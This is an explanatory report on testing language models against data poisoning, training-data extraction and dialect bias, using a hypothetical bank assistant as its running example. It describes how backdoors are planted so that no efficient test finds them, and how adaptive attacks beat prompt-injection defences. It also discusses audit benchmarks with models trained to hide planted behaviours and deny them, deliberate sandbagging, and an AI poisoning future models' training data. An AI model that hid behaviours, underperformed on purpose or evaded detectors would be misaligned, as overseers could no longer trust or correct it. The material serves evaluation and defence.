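None of the 9,600 attempts extracted a secret when the training used differential privacy. That result is much better than the guarantee, which promises almost no protection for a phone number that occurs in 50 records. The loss of accuracy may be larger than necessary, because private training works best with very large batches and this experiment used batches of 64 examples. VaultGemma's batches held about 518,000 sequences.

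The last row also shows that private pretraining doesn't protect data added later. After ordinary fine-tuning, VaultGemma reproduced 45.8% of the secrets it had been trained on 50 times. Private fine-tuning likewise leaves the pretraining data unprotected.

### Checking the guarantee with an audit

A proof about an algorithm is worth little if the software does something else. Testers can turn the membership formula around to get a lower bound on the real epsilon:

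ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

Suppose the bank's vendor claims an epsilon of 2. Testers run a membership attack on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and it flags 200 members and 10 non-members. The ratio is 20, so the estimated epsilon is ln 20, or 3.0. Allowing for sampling error lowers this to about 2.3, which is still too high for the claim to be true. If the attack had done no better than chance, the testers would have learned only that this attack failed.

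*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) notes that researchers have found privacy bugs in many implementations. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) tested one that divided each gradient by the batch size before limiting it, rather than after. If the limit is 1 and the batch has 100 examples, one example can move the average by at most 0.01 in the correct version. In the faulty version, an example with a gradient of 50 moves it by 0.5, and noise meant to hide a change of 0.01 won't hide that. The audit exposed the fault at every privacy level tested, while an earlier audit method missed it when the claimed epsilon was larger.

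Cebere and colleagues audited the training software rather than attacking the finished model. They ran each program on two datasets that differed by one record, with the same random numbers, and compared the program's internal values. They found 13 privacy violations across 12 open-source libraries. One program could end up adding no noise, and another used its privacy budget twice but counted it once. They also found that a training setting in Opacus, the library used in the phone-number experiment, reveals the number of records. This matters mainly for small datasets and hardly affects the experiment's result. They found no violations in JAX-Privacy, which supplied parts of VaultGemma's training code, but they stress that a clean audit covers only the datasets and program paths tested.

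An audit can also miss a leak if it measures only how well a model predicts the secret text, as many audits do. Che and colleagues built a model that passed such audits even though a single prompt made it output the text word for word. The deception required a dishonest developer who controlled the training, so this weakness matters most when the bank audits a model from someone it doesn't trust.

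### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Someone who downloads a finished model can't go back and add noise or split the training data, and testing provably can't always make up for this. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, describes two ways a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in a classifier.

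The first uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, and if so gives the attacker's answer. A tester who can only send queries would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. The proof assumes that secure signatures exist. Someone who could read the weights might notice the signature check.

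The second hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. For a type of classifier that starts from a set of random numbers, the trainer draws those numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern, then trains honestly on clean data. Distinguishing these numbers from ordinary random ones would require solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is hard. The proof covers that type of classifier and a simple neural network, but not today's language models.

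In both cases, "hard" means that no algorithm solves the problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the key's length. A faster algorithm than expected would leave the proofs intact if it still exceeded that limit, though attackers might need longer keys. An algorithm within the limit would make the assumption behind the proofs false. No such algorithm is publicly known as of December 2026, either for secure signatures in general or for the lattice problem.

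If their assumptions hold, these proofs mean that no efficient scanner can certify every possible model as clean. Scanners still find many of the backdoors that researchers plant through poisoned data.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether it exists. Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two other colleagues proved this for some tasks in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). In a simplified version, suppose the correct answer g(x) is a weighted sum of the numbers in the input x. For any random input r,

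g(x) = g(x + r) − g(r)

The defender picks a random r, queries the model on x + r and on r instead of on the input x itself, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each query looks random, so a trigger hidden in x never reaches the model. If the model is wrong on 1% of such random inputs, both answers are right at least 98% of the time, and repeating the process with new values of r makes a wrong result very unlikely.

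This works only if the correct answers have a known mathematical structure. Nobody knows how to add random text to a customer's question and then subtract it from the reply.

For language models, defenders have to rely on methods that did well in tests. Rachapudi and colleagues review several of them, and the table lists these and two newer ones.

| Approach | What the defender needs |
|---|---|
| Blend the model's weights with those of clean models | Clean models with the same design |
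| Train the model to imitate a clean one | A suitable clean model |
| Find internal changes that cause harmful answers and train against them | A good guess at the planted behaviour |
| Plant a known backdoor, then train it away | Luck, since the unknown backdoor has to disappear with it |

Rachapudi and colleagues' own method, BackFlush, takes the last approach. It teaches the model extra material and then makes the model unlearn it. They report that this cut attack success to about 1%, kept accuracy on clean inputs at about 99% and preserved the developer's ownership marks.

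In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested when such unlearning also removes other backdoors. They planted eight backdoors in each model (up to 8 billion parameters), then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also removed the one that switched it to French. The same amount of training on clean text had no such effect. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence nearly always survived the removal of other kinds. A backdoor that produces a fraudulent recommendation with set wording might also survive.

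Every trigger in that experiment was a string of three unusual words. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of that form, which wouldn't help against a backdoor triggered by a dialect. They also found that the unlearning of one backdoor spread to another when it changed the model's activations in much the same way as removing the second one directly. This helps to explain the results, but a defender can't make the comparison for a backdoor that nobody has found.

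### Why there is no such guarantee for dialects

No comparable guarantee is known for the equal treatment of dialects. It is easy to write one down. If x and x′ are the same request in two dialects, the bank might want

P(answer to x is in A) ≤ e^ε × P(answer to x′ is in A)

for every such pair and every set of answers A. This has the same form as differential privacy, but it is much harder to prove. A program can list the ways to add or remove one record. It can't list every pair of sentences with the same meaning, and speakers of a dialect may disagree about which pairs belong on the list.

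The bank could try to make the two sides equal by converting every message to standard English before the assistant sees it. With a perfect converter, x and x′ would become the same text and get the same range of answers. A real converter would mistranslate some AAVE grammar, and its mistakes would mostly affect the people the guarantee was meant to protect.

The existing guarantees don't help much with inherited bias, because they limit the influence of single records or small groups of them. A prejudice that appears in thousands of documents would reach nearly every slice and decide the vote. Differential privacy also preserves patterns that many records share, and it may even widen the gap between dialects, because noise that hides rare patterns would make it harder for a model to learn a dialect that appears in few of its training records. Ramesh and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Bagdasaryan,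 Poursaeed and Shmatikov titled *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. A bank that adopts private training should therefore repeat its paired dialect tests afterwards.

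## What evidence would show that a model resists these attacks?

Few models come with a proof, so most claims of resistance rest on tests. Nobody can test the claim that the bank's assistant "resists data poisoning" unless it specifies how much data the attacker can change and what the attacker wants. The claim could also mean that the finished assistant contains no backdoor, which testers study by searching the model. Or it could mean that the bank's training process would withstand someone who tried to plant one, which they study by poisoning copies of the model.

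*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing attack success rates makes sense only when testers have defined the attacker's goals, the conditions of the attack and what counts as success. It cites a paper that reported 89% success for a new jailbreak and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 chances to succeed on each request, while the older one had one. If a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, 392 tries have a 98% chance of producing at least one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, without a jailbreak, and got at least one response that counted as a success on 83% of them. Some of those requests weren't harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

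### A claim that someone could check

The bank could instead report the following (all the numbers are invented). The attacker can supply at most 100 of the 20,000 transcripts used for fine-tuning, but can't change the base model or the training software. The testers trained ten poisoned copies of the assistant, each with a different attack, and designed two of the attacks to get past the bank's data filter. They counted any recommendation of the attacker's lender as a success, and saw none when they sent each copy 1,000 requests containing its trigger. The filter discarded 2% of honest transcripts, and the assistant's score on ordinary banking questions fell from 91% to 90%.

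This claim clearly doesn't cover a backdoor in the base model. Stating what the attacker can access matters because attackers may reach parts of a system that testers never examine. In *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?*, Amgain, Paria and colleagues (2026) split a backdoor between a model's weights and the chip that ran it, and defences that inspected only the model missed it.

Evidence that a model resists an attack should include the defence's false-positive rate and any loss of capability, as well as the attack's success rate. A detector in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) had false-positive rates of 5.2% to 7.6% on unpoisoned models. At those rates, a service that received a million harmless messages would get 52,000 to 76,000 false alarms. Loss of capability can be just as serious. One defence that Kabir and colleagues tested reduced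 the success of inversion attacks to chance, but the classifiers then did no better than random guessing at their own tasks.

### What zero successes in 1,000 trials means

The limit of about 3/n for failed extraction attempts works for any attack. It comes from the chance of seeing no success in n independent trials, (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the true success rate. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

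p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an attack never succeeds in 1,000 trials, the upper limit on its success rate is 0.3%. The true rate could be far lower, but the test can't show that. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies such rates by the number of uses to estimate how many failures to expect. A rate of 0.3% would mean about 3,000 failures in a million similar uses. To lower the limit to one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a success.

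Tests can also leave a claim undecided. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses exact 95% intervals to classify promises about error rates. A promise is kept if the whole interval lies within the promised limit, broken if the whole interval lies above it, and otherwise undetermined. These intervals are two-sided, which raises the upper limit for zero successes in 1,000 trials to 0.37%. If the bank had promised a rate below 0.1%, the result would be undetermined, and it would take about 3,700 trials without a success to count the promise as kept.

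The number of trials depends on what the testers want to generalise to. The stress-testing paper collected 9,000 answers per model from 90 prompts. If none of those answers had been harmful, the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers to the same 90 prompts would be about 0.03%. But the upper limit on the share of similar prompts that can produce harmful answers would be about 3.3%, because the test sampled only 90 prompts.

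The count also changes with the definition of failure. The same paper compares three definitions: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus failures to refuse, and both of these plus gibberish. A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish would show up only under the third definition.

### A trigger that nobody tried

The chance of failure on a message is

P(failure) = P(trigger) × P(failure | trigger) + P(no trigger) × P(failure | no trigger)

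Tests that never contain the trigger measure only the last factor. Suppose the bank's secret phrase always sets off the backdoor but occurs by chance in only one in a million ordinary messages. A test of 1,000 ordinary messages would miss it 99.9% of the time. The 0.3% limit would still be correct for ordinary customers, who would rarely use the phrase, but it would not apply to an attacker, who can put the phrase in every message.

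*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that a deployed model often gets orders of magnitude more queries than its testers sent, and presents a way to forecast rare failures from a small test. The forecast relies on test queries that resemble the real ones, so it can't anticipate a trigger missing from the sample, and more data of the same kind doesn't solve this.

A dialect can be missing from a test in the same way. If 20 of the 1,000 messages were in AAVE and none of them failed, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate for AAVE speakers would be 14%, not 0.3%. If none were in AAVE, the test would give no limit for them.

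### Planting something for the testers to find

Recovering planted codes before trusting a failed extraction is a positive control, which checks that testers can find a problem known to exist. The bank could run positive controls for all three threats by giving its red team several copies of the assistant, some with a planted backdoor, some with canaries in the training data, some trained to offer AAVE speakers more expensive mortgages, and some unaltered. The team shouldn't know which is which. The unaltered copies would show how often the team reports a problem that isn't there.

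Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the 56 models in *AuditBench* to test how well audits find hidden behaviours. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained the models not to admit to it. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool used a second AI model to write many different openings for the target to complete, and raised the success rate to 58.0%.

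The result depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. For models trained on documents that described it, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs. For models trained on demonstrations, the tool helped much less, and the benefit largely disappeared when the training against confession was stronger. A team that practised only on the easier models would badly overestimate its ability to find planted behaviour. Hu and colleagues found that poison stating a rule survived later training better than demonstrations did. The more durable kind may therefore also be easier to find, though neither study tested both durability and ease of detection.

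The agent in *AuditBench* was told that every target had a planted behaviour, whereas real testers don't know whether theirs does. It also always made ten guesses, so the success rate doesn't show how often it would report a planted behaviour in a clean model.

Controls can also be too similar to each other. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested three detectors in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*. The detectors did well on a standard collection, catching 69% to 81% of the backdoored models. The team then planted backdoors in small text classifiers using unusually heavy or unusually light training. Each change made detection harder in 12 of 18 comparisons, and in one case a detector's accuracy on backdoored models fell from 100% to 0%. An attacker can freely choose how heavily to train, so the bank's controls should vary this too.

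Blind controls take a lot of work, and a small number of them supports only modest conclusions. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether a team could identify models that deliberately underperform. It gives no detection rate because it had only ten models and one team, which could not repeat the exercise blind after learning the answers. Even a team that found all ten of ten planted backdoors could claim with 95% confidence only that it finds more than 74% of backdoors of that kind.

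### Letting the attacker study the defence

Positive controls test the red team, whereas adaptive attacks test the defence by assuming that the attacker knows how it works and can design around it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks against 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). Most of the original papers had reported attack success near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

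One defence, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after any untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. Another, Spotlighting, marks the trusted text. A fixed set of known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but an automated search that kept revising its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. In a public contest with over 500 participants, people found 178 successful attacks on Prompt Sandwiching and 265 on Spotlighting.

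Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could fail, not how much computing power that would take. A weak defence might still be useful to a bank worried about casual fraudsters. They didn't experiment with poisoned training data, but they cite earlier work in which defences against backdoors, poisoning and membership inference failed in much the same way.

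Privacy tests may need to change the records they use as well as the attack. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) notes that some defences disguise a model's confidence without changing its decisions, so testers should attack the decisions. It also recommends choosing test records, called canaries, that are as exposed as the most vulnerable real record. For an ordinary classifier, deliberately mislabelled records work well because the model can fit them only by memorising them.

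A defence can also do well under this kind of test. The attacker in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* trained the model to suppress the signal that the detector measures, and the backdoor disappeared too. This result is better evidence than a high detection rate against an attacker who didn't know about the detector, but it covers only one way of evading the detector.

### Can an automated judge count the successes?

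Software can check exactly whether an answer names a certain lender or contains a planted code. Deciding whether an answer is harmful, or worse than another, takes judgement, and testers often leave that to a language model. If a is the true success rate, s is the share of real successes the judge recognises and f is the share of harmless answers it wrongly counts, the expected result is

reported rate = s × a + f × (1 − a)

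If the judge wrongly marks 2% of safe answers as failures (f = 2%), a model that never fails would appear to fail 20 times in 1,000. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time. A judge that classifies about 80% of each system's answers correctly reports a failure rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other, because the mix of missed failures and false alarms differs between them.

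*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with people on 6,642 answers from attacked models. One judge had already flagged all of them as harmful, but people rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Earlier studies had found high agreement between automated judges and people, but they used answers that looked more like ordinary text.

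The people labelled only answers that the first judge had flagged, so the study doesn't measure how many harmful answers that judge missed. Those misses are a more serious error than false alarms for a claim of resistance. If a judge recognises only half of the real successes, then zero reported successes in 1,000 trials puts the upper limit on the success rate at 0.6%, not 0.3%. The bank should have people read a random sample of the answers that its judge passed. If they read 300 and find nothing wrong, up to 1% of the passed answers could still be failures, so even this check is fairly weak for rare failures.

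### How the brief shapes the findings

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the instructions from 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then gave 45 sets of instructions to the same AI attacker. Of the 20,812 attacks, those based on instructions with worked examples succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for the rest. Attacks succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they didn't. The examples and definitions came from only five original templates, so other features of those templates may explain part of both differences.

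The experiment varied the kind of harm more systematically, which affected the odds of a successful attack almost as much as the choice of target model. It used AI attackers and studied physical harm, psychological harm and loss of autonomy, so the effect sizes may not carry over to human testers or to poisoning. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms that its instructions never mentioned, and that conclusion should carry over. Testers told to "get the assistant to say something harmful" have little reason to write the same mortgage question in two dialects, so the bank should publish its brief along with the results.

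### Ranking the evidence

The tables run from the weakest evidence to the strongest. For data poisoning:

| Evidence | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Normal scores on ordinary benchmarks | Poison that makes the model much worse overall |
| No bad behaviour in a search with many prompts | Reliable backdoors with the triggers that testers tried |
| A clean result from a scanner that found planted backdoors in blind tests | Most backdoors similar to the planted ones |
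| The same result after attackers tried to evade the scanner | Most backdoors made with those methods of evasion |
| A certified vote among models trained on separate slices | A change in the certified answer from any attack on up to a stated number of records |

Provenance records don't fit on this scale because they are evidence about the data rather than the model. Even the certified vote doesn't cover the base model that all the voting models share.

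For model inversion and other leaks of training data:

| Evidence | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The model refuses direct requests for personal data | Leaks to people who simply ask in that way |
| Extraction fails, but nobody tested the method on known records | Very little |
| Extraction fails with a method that recovers planted canaries | Easy leaks, to that method, of records at least as exposed as the canaries |
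| Adaptive membership attacks do no better than chance at a very low false-positive rate | Large leaks about the tested records to those attacks |
| Differential privacy, with an audit of the software | Any attack that learns more about one record than the stated limit allows |

The differential privacy guarantee in the last row weakens as epsilon increases, so the canary test is better evidence when epsilon is very large. Neither rules out guesses based on population statistics.

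For bias-triggered attacks:

| Evidence | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| A good score on a benchmark that names social groups | Obvious stereotyping in those questions |
| Good answers to a separate set of questions in the dialect | Complete failure to serve its speakers |
| Matched requests, written or checked by native speakers and scored blind | Gaps above a stated size, in those tasks and that dialect |
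| The same test, after it has detected a planted gap, repeated on new requests | Gaps that the first set of requests missed by chance |

No proof of resistance is available for this threat, so matched tests are the best evidence. They can show that a gap is too small to be worth exploiting, whoever caused it.

### What companies report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) meets several parts of this standard for jailbreaks. OpenAI gives 95% intervals, and half of the prompts in its fixed tests came from an attacker that it had not used to produce training data. Other attackers adapt to the model's replies over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands all n of an attacker's attempts. For malicious instructions in material the model reads, the defence's average success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, a large improvement that still implies about 2,100 successful attacks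 in a million similar attempts. In a September 9 revision, OpenAI added that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

These tests cover what people send to the model, not what someone put in its training data. Outsiders have practically no way to check that data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* gives the size of the text as "more than 10 trillion tokens" and describes it in general terms, such as web content and source code. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues would make up at most one in 24 million of those tokens.

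Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has headings in its table of contents for prompt injection, political even-handedness, a benchmark of social bias and possible blind spots in its automated audit, but none for data poisoning, training-data extraction or dialect. Anthropic may have covered these under other headings or tested them without publishing the results. It does say that it removes duplicates from its training data, which reduces memorisation. Anthropic's April risk report on Claude Mythos Preview lists the poisoning of future models' training data as a risk, but with Claude itself as the attacker.

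Other sources provide some evidence on leakage and dialect. Google reported memorisation tests for its Gemma models, Ahmed and colleagues extracted books from four commercial models, and Alseelawi and Aljumaily tested 27 models in Iraqi Arabic. Outsiders can run such tests through an ordinary interface, but they can't train a poisoned copy of a commercial model from scratch. Reviews of system cards don't fill that gap either. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares three companies' system cards for transparency and verifiability, and expressly doesn't evaluate the models.

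### What the law and official guidance require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, the poisoning of pretrained components and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of trials. It mentions bias in systems that keep learning from their own outputs, and Article 10 requires providers to examine training data for bias that could lead to discrimination, but neither article mentions dialect.

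The bank's loan classifier would count as high-risk because it assesses people's creditworthiness. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for such systems to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028.

NIST's voluntary *Generative AI Profile* (2024) recommends red teaming for resistance to data poisoning and membership inference, among other attacks, and separately recommends measuring how well a system performs for different demographic groups. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* (2025) has separate tests for poisoned training sets, membership inference, inversion and biased content. A bank that followed both would look for all three threats in some form, but would still have to add the matched dialect pairs itself.

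Some of these tests also have few standard tools. When Shumaker and colleagues reviewed existing toolkits in 2025, they found none with risk measures for model inversion. They ran each configuration of their own tool 30 times and calculated 95% intervals, which show how much its scores vary between runs.
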